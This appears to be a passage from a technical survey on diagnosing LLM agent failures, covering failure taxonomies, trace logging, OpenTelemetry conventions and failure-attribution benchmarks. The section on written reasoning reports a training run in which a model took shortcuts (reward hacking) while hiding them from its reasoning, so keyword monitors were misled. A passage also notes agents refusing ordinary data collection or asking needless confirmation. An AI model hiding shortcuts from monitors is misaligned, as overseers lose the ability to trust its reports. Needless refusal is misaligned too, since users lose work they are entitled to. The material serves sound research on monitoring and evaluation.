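Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 20% by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or about 0.88. The three pairs of annotators reached κ values of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90.

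The procedure helps explain this high figure. The annotators shared guidelines and definitions, chose only one category per run and settled ambiguous cases with a checklist of yes/no questions. For example, a failure was one of adherence if the agent departed from a correct plan, and a misalignment if the plan itself was wrong. The 30 runs also came from the three sources that had shaped the categories, and none came from the older collections. The figure shows that trained annotators can apply the definitions consistently to familiar kinds of runs, but another team studying other agents might agree less.

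### MAST and agents in IT operations

Several later studies build on MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. To develop it, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts read 150 runs of systems in which several agents work together. The result was 14 failure modes in three groups, with a κ of 0.88 measured on 15 runs. The groups and their shares are:

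- system design issues, such as repeated steps or lost conversation history (44.2%);
- misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification (32.3%);
- task verification, such as stopping too early or checking the result wrongly (23.5%).

These shares come from labels assigned to 1,642 runs by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, rather than by the experts. The shares differ from one system to another.

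*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies MAST to 310 runs of an agent that diagnoses outages in simulated IT systems. It reports no agreement figure. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent's actions contradicted its reasoning in 31%, 92% and 94% of failed runs respectively.

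Sebin and colleagues also looked at successful runs, which most studies leave out. Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, often for good reason. An engineer, for example, may have to query the same measurement several times to see whether a service has recovered. If the model also repeated steps in 95% of its failed runs, repetition would top a list of failures but would barely help distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

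Incorrect verification, in which an agent wrongly concludes that its work is right, was a better warning sign. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 52% more common in failed runs than in successful ones. Sebin and colleagues list it both as a fatal flaw and as a failure from which an agent can recover, so a developer who finds it in a failed run has to check whether it caused the failure.

### Where annotators disagree

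Agreement is often lower than in these two projects. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems on web tasks, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash. They condensed MAST into four categories. Three annotators chose a main category for each run and reached a κ of 0.62 (Fleiss' version, for more than two annotators). A fourth person then reviewed the labels, and the final set of categories differed from the three annotators' combined set in 21% of runs.

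In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two people label 200 failed runs of leading models from early 2026, using 12 failure modes. Agreement between the two labellers (κ) was 0.66 overall but below 0.5 for six of the modes, which the researchers merged into "others". Gemini 3.1 Pro then labelled 6,028 runs, although its agreement with the human reference labels was only 0.51.

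In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts agreed more readily on visible faults, such as code that contradicted the agent's report, than on faults in how the agent reflected on its own work.

Annotators can also agree because they started from the same draft labels. Zhao and colleagues report a κ of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label, for their failed coding runs, but Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels before two people checked them, which may have raised agreement.

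Agreement between readers doesn't prove that a label is right, since two readers can make the same mistake. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), an annotator with a software background named a mistake in 23 of 30 failed runs. Only two of those 23 mistakes were in the part of the run found to be decisive through repeated continuations. The result comes from a single annotator, but it is a reason to treat any estimate of how common a failure is as provisional if it is based on reading alone.

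### How the task and the model change the ranking

Even with the same model and the same categories, the most common failure can change from task to task. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five kinds of task. (A separate benchmark for failure attribution has the same name.) They divided each task into subtasks, labelled the first subtask that failed and was not later corrected, and identified six failure modes. They report no agreement figure for the labels.

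GPT-4.1 failed 53 of the 150 tasks analyzed. In 14 cases it processed a tool's output wrongly, in 13 it did not find all the data it needed, and in 12 it ran out of turns or tokens. The main cause varied by type of task. In medical-records tasks, where a tool returned only part of a patient's history by default, 10 of 11 failures came from not finding all the data. In file-system tasks, 7 of 13 came from not following the user's instructions. In customer-relationship tasks, 5 of 6 came from running out of turns or tokens.

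That last number depends on the test as much as on the agent. Song and colleagues allowed 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. With higher limits, fewer of the same agent's runs would end this way.

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, show how much the frequency of errors depends on the model. Deep search agents look for specific facts on the web, while deep research agents write long reports from many sources. People defined the error categories by reading sample runs, and GPT-5 then assigned the labels. The paper reports no check of how well GPT-5's labels agree with human ones. The table gives the number of deep search runs with each of two errors, out of about 100 runs on each set of tasks. Both models ran in the same harness.

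| Task set | Stopped too early: GPT-5 mini | Stopped too early: MiroThinker-30B | Ineffective queries: GPT-5 mini | Ineffective queries: MiroThinker-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 20 | 4 | 41 | 47 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 38 | 1 | 20 | 25 |
| GAIA | 41 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| XBench-DS | 75 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

On XBench-DS, GPT-5 mini's most common error by far was stopping too early. MiroThinker almost never did this, but more often ignored useful evidence it had already found. On BrowseComp, the most common error for both models was ineffective queries.

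Some of these errors did not prevent a correct answer. GPT-5 mini answered 41% of the XBench-DS questions correctly, although GPT-5 labeled only 19% of GPT-5 mini's runs free of errors. At least 22 of the 100 runs therefore had both an error label and a correct answer.

The two deep research agents also failed differently. One, built on GPT-5, drifted from the original goal in 51 of 100 reports and made unsupported claims in 25. The other, built on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in 7 and made unsupported claims in 80. The agents differed in both model and harness, so either or both could explain the difference.

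A more capable model can also fail for reasons that don't affect a weaker one. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) ran three agent systems on 34 programming tasks with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 54 of its 102 runs, and GPT-4o in 46 of 102. GPT-4o sometimes produced a valid plan but then stopped to ask for unnecessary confirmation or refused to collect data from a website. Three of the researchers read the logs of all 104 failures and agreed by discussion on 19 causes across planning, execution and the final response. They don't report an agreement score (κ) or the share of failures due to each cause, so their list can help a developer recognise a failure but not estimate how common it is.

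The point at which agents usually fail can also change between generations of the same model family. In the security tasks of *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash usually failed before it had observed the state of the system it was investigating. Gemini 3.7 usually got that far but still often failed afterwards, so a fix for the older model's problem would help the newer one less. The published share of each failure type is more likely to carry over between similar agents. *ProbeAgent* (2026) examined 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of model and harness and found that related combinations had more failure modes in common.

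### One run can fit several categories

Since one mistake often leads to another, a ranking of failures also depends on which mistake the annotators count. Song and colleagues count the first failed subtask, while Barke and colleagues count the earliest failure the agent did not recover from. Zhao and colleagues choose the error that determined the outcome, which may not be the first. MAST allows several labels per run.

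The rule matters a great deal in long runs but little in short or simple ones. Barke and colleagues marked 52 failures in 39 τ-bench runs, but 295 in 44 Magentic-One runs. In one Magentic-One run, the annotators of an earlier dataset had attributed the failure to a problem that the system later solved by switching to another agent. Barke and colleagues instead chose a later step, where the system invented a file path and never recovered.

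The refund run from the first section could reasonably be put in any of three categories, and the choice determines which total it adds to. Under Song and colleagues' rule, the first failed subtask is finding the current policy, so the run counts as a failure to gather information. An annotator who blames step 5, where the agent ignores the restocking fee in the return record, would call it misread tool output. Under MAST, the agent's assurance that the refund follows the shop's policy could count as incorrect verification.

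None of the three sets of categories would directly show that the old policy page should have been removed. Most categories describe what the agent did, and the same behaviour can begin in several layers. Barke and colleagues list nine categories, but none covers a search that returns the wrong document without an error. Bi and colleagues' categories "insufficient context" and "wrong context" come closer to identifying the layer, but wrong context can still come from the prompt, the search or memory.

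Song and colleagues show how a failure category can mislead. Their agents often made mistakes in simple comparisons and calculations with tool results, which looks like weak reasoning. But the model consistently got the same operation right when given only the numbers it needed, so the researchers concluded that irrelevant material in the context window had caused the errors. In that case, a better-organised tool result would help more than a model that is better at arithmetic.

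Broad categories also hide differences that affect how to fix a failure. *ProbeAgent* describes some agents that transfer a customer to a human but omit the required closing actions, and others that keep researching until the run ends without creating the requested file. Both failures leave a task unfinished, but the first needs a check after the transfer and the second needs a limit on research.

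Categories drawn from one kind of system can miss failures in another. When Barke and colleagues automatically applied their categories to 1,022 runs from the MAST collection, 7.6% received a label that has no counterpart in MAST. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only when agents act for different people and keep private information, such as an agent never discovering that another has a needed ability.

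### Patterns across the studies

The most consistent finding is that agents fail to obtain or use the right information. Misread tool output accounts for about 31% of the 170 failures that Barke and colleagues labelled. In 30 of GPT-4.1's 53 failures in Song and colleagues' data, the model either did not gather information or processed a tool's output wrongly. *Claw-Eval* (2026) covers newer models and counts only tasks that a model failed in all three attempts, which reduces the influence of chance. The largest of its eight categories, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the supplied data. People defined these categories from 100 runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned the labels. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute most decisive errors in coding runs to mistakes about what the agent knew or had evidence for.

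Malformed tool calls are rare. They were the decisive failure in only one of Barke and colleagues' 170 runs, and in Yu and colleagues' test of MiroThinker, fewer than 0.5% of steps contained a call the software could not parse. Choosing an unsuitable tool was much more common. With leading models from early 2026, Shi and colleagues saw occasional syntax errors and missing files, but far more wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since the project's reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken.

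The exact shares from older work are out of date. Lu and colleagues used only models from 2024, GPT-4o produced the τ-bench failures in Barke and colleagues' table, and the MAST shares describe older systems. Song and colleagues' models date from early 2025. The categories are still a useful checklist for reading a new failure, but to know which failures are common, a developer needs to count those the current agent makes on its own tasks.

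Even an accurate count of failures does not show how much a repair will achieve. In *Claw-Eval*, five categories each accounted for more than 14% of failures, so eliminating the largest would leave about 78% of them. Fixing one failure can also expose others that the first had prevented. When Song and colleagues changed the medical tools to help GPT-4.1 find complete records, the ten failures from missing data disappeared, but the agent read much more text and four runs failed at the resource limit. Total failures fell from 11 to 5.

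## What must be logged to find the cause of a failure?

To find out why a particular agent fails, a developer has to work from its traces. A trace that records only what the agent wrote is often not enough, because it leaves out the input the model was responding to.

### How a trace is built

Most tracing tools store a run as a set of nested records called spans. A span covers one operation, such as a model call, and holds its start time, end time and details. It also holds three identifiers: its own, that of the operation that started it (its parent), and one that all spans in the trace share. Software uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the nesting. For the first four steps of the refund run, the result could look like this:

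```
run: refund request
├─ model call 1
├─ tool call: look up order (wrong number)
├─ model call 2
├─ tool call: look up order
├─ model call 3
├─ tool call: search policies
│  └─ retrieval: policy documents
├─ model call 4
└─ tool call: save note
```

When an agent requests several tool calls at once, the order of the spans isn't enough to match each result to its request. A tool-call identifier recorded in both the model's request and the tool's result links the two. A conversation identifier links runs that belong to the same exchange with a customer. The harness also needs to store the identifier of the run that wrote each memory note, so that a developer who finds a false note months later can trace it to that run.

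### The fields that diagnosis needs

Each field in a trace helps by excluding possible causes.

| Field | What it can rule out | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to each model call | If the right rule is in the input, the agent did not fail for lack of it | The current policy is in none of the inputs |
| Retrieved passages, with versions and scores | If the current version came back, the search did not miss it | The search returned last year's page |
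| Memory reads and writes | If the agent read no old notes, an earlier run did not mislead it through memory | The agent wrote "$100" itself, after the search |
| Tool arguments and results | If the arguments were already wrong, the tool did not introduce the error | The agent requested $100, and the tool paid $100 |
| Versions of the model, prompt and harness | If they match those of a successful run, an upgrade does not explain the difference | A rerun on the same versions is a fair comparison |
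| Final state | If the database contains the refund, the agent did not invent it | The refund exists but is $15 too high |

The log must include the exact text the harness sent to the model. A list of retrieved pages is not enough, because the harness may shorten or drop a page before the model receives it, and compaction may remove it later.

Here is a possible record of the search in step 3, with invented values:

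```json
{
  "trace_id": "refund-0412",
  "span_id": "07",
  "parent_id": "06",
  "operation": "retrieval",
  "query": "refund for opened goods",
  "store_version": "2026-12-01",
  "documents": [
    {"id": "returns-policy", "version": "2025", "score": 0.91},
    {"id": "shipping-rates", "version": "2026", "score": 0.64}
  ]
}
```

Without the version field, the entry "returns-policy" would look correct. The developer can use the store version to check whether the 2026 policy was in the store that day, and so decide whether to repair the ranking or add the page. The record shows which substitution to test, but it does not prove that the old page caused the overpayment.

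### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for traces and other operating data, so that tools from different companies can read them. Its conventions for generative AI specify which spans an agent should produce and what to call their fields.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old documentation page, directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that, as of August 21, the conventions still had the status "Development" and the repository had no official release. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. Developers comparing traces from different months may therefore have to translate field names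 first.

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for model calls, retrievals and tool calls, among others. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add spans for creating and calling an agent. Some fields are required or recommended, while others are "opt-in", meaning the software leaves them out unless the developer asks for them.

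| Span | Required or recommended, at least where available | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Agent call | Agent name and version, conversation identifier | Input messages |
| Model call | Model requested, model that answered, temperature, token counts, reason for stopping | Instructions, input and output messages, tool definitions |
| Retrieval | Data source | Query, documents with identifiers and scores |
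| Tool call | Tool name and description, call identifier | Arguments, result |

The two model fields are separate because a request for a general name such as "gpt-4" may reach a particular dated version.

The default fields suit questions about speed and cost. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, for example, opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The default fields are of little use for diagnosing the refund run, because a developer would need nearly everything in the right-hand column. A default trace would show a series of completed calls with their durations. Only the call with the mistyped order number in step 1 would be likely to carry an error code, and that mistake did no harm.

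Opting in to every field still leaves gaps. The April version specifies an identifier and a score for each retrieved document, but not the document's version. It also has no standard operation for reading or writing memory, no field for the prompt's version in a model call, and no standard record of the final state. Developers can add such fields themselves, and the project may have closed some of these gaps since the move. According to Greptime, version 1.41 added a span for whole workflows and a count of the tokens a model uses for reasoning.

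A convention produces no data until somebody writes code that follows it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that for each agent framework, engineers must find places to attach the recording code, match the framework's operations to the standard ones, test the result and update it when the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code.

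### What happens when fields are missing

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much a diagnosis suffers when a log lacks inputs and configuration. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs from three systems:

- Captain-Agent, which assembles a team of agents for each task (85 runs);
- Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under a coordinating agent (91 runs);
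- SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software (44 runs).

The first two systems worked on general questions and web research from public benchmarks, and SWE-agent on software problems from SWE-bench Verified.

To record the runs without changing the agents, the researchers placed a proxy between each system and its model. The proxy stored and forwarded every request and response. It also recorded tool calls and results where they were visible to it. This is an easy way to obtain exact inputs from an existing agent. A check of the final state is still necessary, because this kind of proxy cannot record what a tool changed in a database unless the tool reports it.

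Each trace also includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code. Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience building such systems, then labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step, which is the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, the missed check counted as the decisive step. For example, if a refund system's search found the wrong policy and a separate payment auditor then approved the refund, the annotators would blame the auditor's approval rather than the search.

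The annotators first worked independently. Their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which like κ corrects for chance. They then discussed uncertain cases until all three agreed.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to name the component and the step, given the correct answer to the task or, for software problems, the test results. Using one of two methods, it either read the whole trace in a single prompt or worked as an agent that could list all outputs and open the input and output of any step. The table shows how often each method gave the correct diagnosis.

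| Fields available | Component, single prompt | Step, single prompt | Component, agent | Step, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Inputs mattered most for finding the step that caused the failure. The agent's step accuracy fell by 11 points without inputs and by 7 without metadata. Without both, it fell by 13, less than the sum, probably because the two overlap (an agent's prompt, for example, can appear in both).

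When both fields were missing, step accuracy fell by 43% in relative terms and component accuracy by 18%. (The paper reports the same differences as gains of 76% and 22% from restoring the fields.) A reader can often guess from the outputs which component caused the failure, but has to know what information that component had before each action to tell which action was wrong.

These results also suggest that low scores on Who&When, an older benchmark for failure attribution, may be partly due to its logs. It has 184 failed runs but records only what the agents produced. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer cannot reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. They reran the original system for one such case to recover the missing inputs, and most of the ambiguity disappeared. The 21% rests on their own reading of the cases, but a second comparison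 supports the same conclusion. When GPT-4o received only the outputs of TraceElephant runs in a single prompt, it found the right step in 16% of them, compared with the 12.5% to 13.5% originally reported for the same model on Who&When.

Testing diagnosis on output-only logs is still realistic for a company that buys an agent and cannot see the agent's inputs. Such a company should expect less certain diagnoses or ask the supplier for fuller traces.

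A complete trace is not nearly enough, however. Even when given every field and the right answer, GPT-4o missed the decisive step in about 70% of runs. In Magentic-One runs, it found 52% of the decisive steps in the latest third but only 8% of those in the earliest third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning mistakes become visible only after later work has failed. They tested other models on this task but report the effect of removing fields only for GPT-4o, so a current model might lose more or less accuracy without them.

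The researchers also gave the diagnosing agent a working copy of each system, in which it could rerun a suspected step with a changed input and watch the next three steps. This raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and component accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. Step accuracy improved in all three systems, but the gain amounts to only about seven runs in 220. Rerunning a step also requires state that a trace may not contain, such as the contents of a database when the step originally ran.

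### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may omit or misstate what led to the action, because the model generates it as it generates any other text. If the refund agent wrote "opened goods get a full refund", the developer would have a belief to trace back, but it might not be the one that led to the action. An agent's actions can also contradict its reasoning, as they often did in the failed runs that Sebin and colleagues studied.

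Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the intended task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The paper gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

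According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for these words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline in these words.

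The training run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often released models hide shortcuts. About one shortcut in nine went unmentioned even at the start of training. A developer who rents a model usually cannot check how the provider trained its reasoning.

Some models may also do part of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. If so, even a complete log of its text would omit some of its reasoning.

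Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can suggest causes to test. If the refund agent's reasoning cites last year's policy, the developer can look for that page in the input and then test whether replacing it changes the outcome. If the reasoning doesn't mention the restocking fee, the agent may have overlooked the entry in the return record, or it may have considered the fee without writing about it. Reasoning text also can't make up for missing inputs. Who&When includes some reasoning, and Chen and colleagues argue that the important omission from its traces is the exact context of each model call.

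### Volume, personal data and access

Full inputs take up a lot of space because the harness sends the history again with every model call. If each call adds *d* tokens to the history, a log of every input over *n* calls contains

*d* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

tokens. With 2,000 new tokens per call and 50 calls, this comes to 2.55 million tokens, although the run contains only 100,000 different ones. A harness can avoid most of the repetition by storing each message once and recording, for each call, which messages it contained. After compaction, it has to store the shortened history as well.

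Splitting a long conversation into small records can produce so many that they are hard to search and connect. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry stopped recording every message as a separate event for this reason.

Companies can also save space by keeping only some of their traces. If they keep only those with error messages, they will discard most silent failures, including the refund run. A random sample would contain some silent failures, but it doesn't help when a customer complains about a run that the company did not keep.

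Privacy is a harder problem because the refund trace contains a customer's name and purchases, and perhaps an address and payment details. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal information and advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default. It also cites storage costs, legal requirements and the need to control access to operating data and user data separately.

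For agents already in use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing this content separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer can then see how long a call took without seeing the customer's messages, and the company can require special permission to open them. The April 2026 version did not yet define a common way to record these references. The company also has to decide how long to keep the content. If it deletes messages after two weeks and a bookkeeper notices the missing $15 after three weeks, the trace will refer to messages that no longer exist.

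A company can avoid much of this by testing with invented customers before release. OpenTelemetry considers recording full content in traces suitable for such test environments if the volume is manageable. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues similarly used public tasks and a browser without personal profiles. They automatically filtered possible personal identifiers out of the traces and inspected every trace by hand before releasing them.

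Tests built from real conversations raise the privacy problem again. Removing all personal details would protect customers but could remove evidence of what caused the failure. A better method is to replace each person's name with a distinct placeholder and use it throughout the trace. If every name becomes "customer", a developer cannot see that the agent opened the wrong person's order.

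## Can a model reading the log tell where a run went wrong?

Human annotators in a study by Barke and colleagues needed an average of about 22 minutes per run to find the step that ruined it. A language model can read the same log for a few cents, so researchers have tried to automate this task, called failure attribution. On the most widely used benchmark, recent models find the right step in about half of short runs and a third of long ones. Such scores can be misleading, because on some benchmarks a guess that ignores the log does just as well.

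### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that many later studies use. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, keep the earlier steps, adjust the later ones accordingly, and call the result τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Step *t* is decisive if this turns failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts:

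*t*\* = min { *t* : *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

In the refund run, several steps qualify. A better search in step 3 would have found the current policy, and paying $85 in step 6 would have been right whatever came before. Step 3 is the earliest, so it is the decisive step.

The definition leaves room for judgement because it does not specify how much the later steps may change. If they may change freely, correcting the harmless typing error in step 1 would also rescue the run, since everything after it could then go right. Annotators have to imagine a plausible continuation, which they usually do not test. Qi and colleagues, for example, told their annotators they did not have to carry out the correction, and gave them draft diagnoses from three models.

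Barke and colleagues instead go by what happened in the recorded run and choose the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. The two definitions can lead to different answers when an agent recovers from one serious mistake and later makes another.

### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the runs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled these by discussion.

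The researchers then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, diagnose the runs in three ways:

- All-at-once: the model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and step.
- Step-by-step: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and continues until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes seven decisions.

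The table shows how often each method was right. Each figure is the average of two tests, one in which the model was given the correct answer to the task and one in which it was not.

| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step-by-step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
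| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Averaged over short and long logs, all-at-once was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Step-by-step was best at naming the step, but its 14.2% accuracy was barely better than the 11.6% expected from random choice.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model reads. The model needs an overview of the whole conversation to decide which agent is to blame, but models have trouble picking one detail out of a long text. Reading step by step avoids that problem, but the model may stop at an error that the agent later corrects, such as the mistyped order number in the refund run.

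Rough answers can still be useful. On the long logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the correct step 43% of the time. Across all the Magentic-One runs, each of the three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A developer could use the number of failures attributed to each agent to decide which component to work on first, even if many of the individual diagnoses are wrong.

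Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave plain prompts to five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The long-log percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test included only 28 long logs. If so, the best and worst models differ by four runs on the long logs.

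### Checking each step against rules

AGENTRX, the diagnostic program of Barke and colleagues, gives the model evidence as well as the log. It works in four stages.

1. It converts logs from different systems into one format.
2. A language model writes constraints, which are conditions that a correct run has to meet. Some apply to the whole run and come from the tools' input and output formats and from the company's policy, if there is one. Others come from what has happened in the run so far.
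3. The program goes through the run and checks each step against the constraints that apply to it. Ordinary code checks exact matters, such as whether two numbers match, and a model checks those that require interpretation.
4. A model judge receives the log, the list of violations with the evidence for each, and in some variants a checklist of yes/no questions about types of failure. It names the critical step and the type of failure, and may disregard violations that it considers irrelevant.

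In one τ-bench run, the agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AGENTRX wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's result, and the count did not match the agent's number.

With GPT-5 as the judge, AGENTRX found the critical step in 42.7% of the τ-bench failures, compared with 18.8% for a method adapted from Who&When. The corresponding figures were 82.5% and 64.3% for Flash, the cloud-incident agent, and 61.5% and 32.6% for the older collections. The two methods also give the judge different instructions, so a fairer comparison is between AGENTRX and the same judge without the added evidence.

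| Source of failed runs | Runs | Judge alone | Best variant of AGENTRX |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Older collections | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Over all 170 runs, this amounts to about 95 correct diagnoses instead of 83. This slightly overstates the gain, because Barke and colleagues picked the best variant for each source on the same runs used to measure it. The best variant for Flash used the checklist but not the violations. The gain was largest on τ-bench, which has a written policy, unlike Flash and Magentic-One. Constraints may therefore help most where a company has written down its rules.

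The cheaper version of AGENTRX, which writes all its constraints at once, costs $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone. Writing constraints accounts for about four fifths of this. Both cost much less than 22 minutes of an expert's time.

A real violation can still mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around the file. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run. AGENTRX reported the block, and the judge blamed the block instead of the false assumption. In a Flash run, a database query failed because of a fault at the address that received it. Most of the violations concerned the query's wording and the choice of server, which pointed to the wrong type of failure.

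The same could happen with the refund run. A constraint based on the return record would require the agent to deduct the restocking fee. The payment in step 6 would violate that constraint, but the failure began with the search in step 3.

### When a fixed guess scores as well

A score for finding the decisive step means little unless we know how well a guess would do. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared diagnostic methods with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. They built SILENT-Bench, a collection of τ-bench runs, and located the decisive steps by replaying runs instead of reading the logs.

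For each failed run, a program looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct end state. In the refund run, this would be the payment in step 6, assuming the agent cannot take the money back. Many runs contain no such change because the agent gave up when it could still have reached the goal. For these, Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end of the run.

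Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. In three smaller sets of runs, where most agents had given up, a rule of always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Every other method tested on these sets, including a GPT-4o judge, did worse. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule was hardly better than chance.

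They therefore recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best fixed rule:

*L* = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed rule

On the long logs of Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the best original result. On the short logs, the best rule is to always name the first step, which is right 16% of the time. The best of the newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested beat these rules by more than 25 percentage points on long logs and more than 35 on short ones. The comparison is rough because the sets of runs differ, but these models are clearly doing more than guessing from a step's position.

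This kind of replay confirmed a decisive step in 66 of 596 failures, but the other 530 may still have causes. If an agent wrongly concludes that it cannot help and passes the customer to an employee, the goal is still reachable, so replay finds no decisive step. Zhang and colleagues' definition could still identify the wrong conclusion as decisive. The share of failures with a confirmed decisive step also varies with the agent and the task. For GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks, it was 87% of 199 failures.

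Some of the judges' apparent errors come from this difference in definitions. Mistral-Small-24B, another open model, agreed with the labels in 41% of one set of airline runs. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to name the point where the agent gave up, agreement rose to 85%.

### Telling whether a run failed at all

A developer has to know that a run failed before looking for the cause, and silent failures are hard to notice. Naagarajan and Streif tested several ways to detect them on 660 runs, of which 64 had succeeded. They compared the methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

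A Mistral-Small-24B judge called 99% of the runs failures, so the researchers ranked the runs by the probability it assigned to failure. This ranking did no better than chance (AUROC 0.433). Successful and abandoned runs can end with the same handover to an employee, and only the database shows the difference. The test used one fairly small model and one prompt, so stronger judges may do better.

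A method based on the agent's activations reached 0.787. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers recorded them just before each action and calculated their mean μ and standard deviation σ over successful runs. A step with activations *h*ₜ then gets the score

*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √*d*

where *d* is the number of activations. The score is high if the agent's internal state is unusual for a successful run, and the highest-scoring step gives the score for the run.

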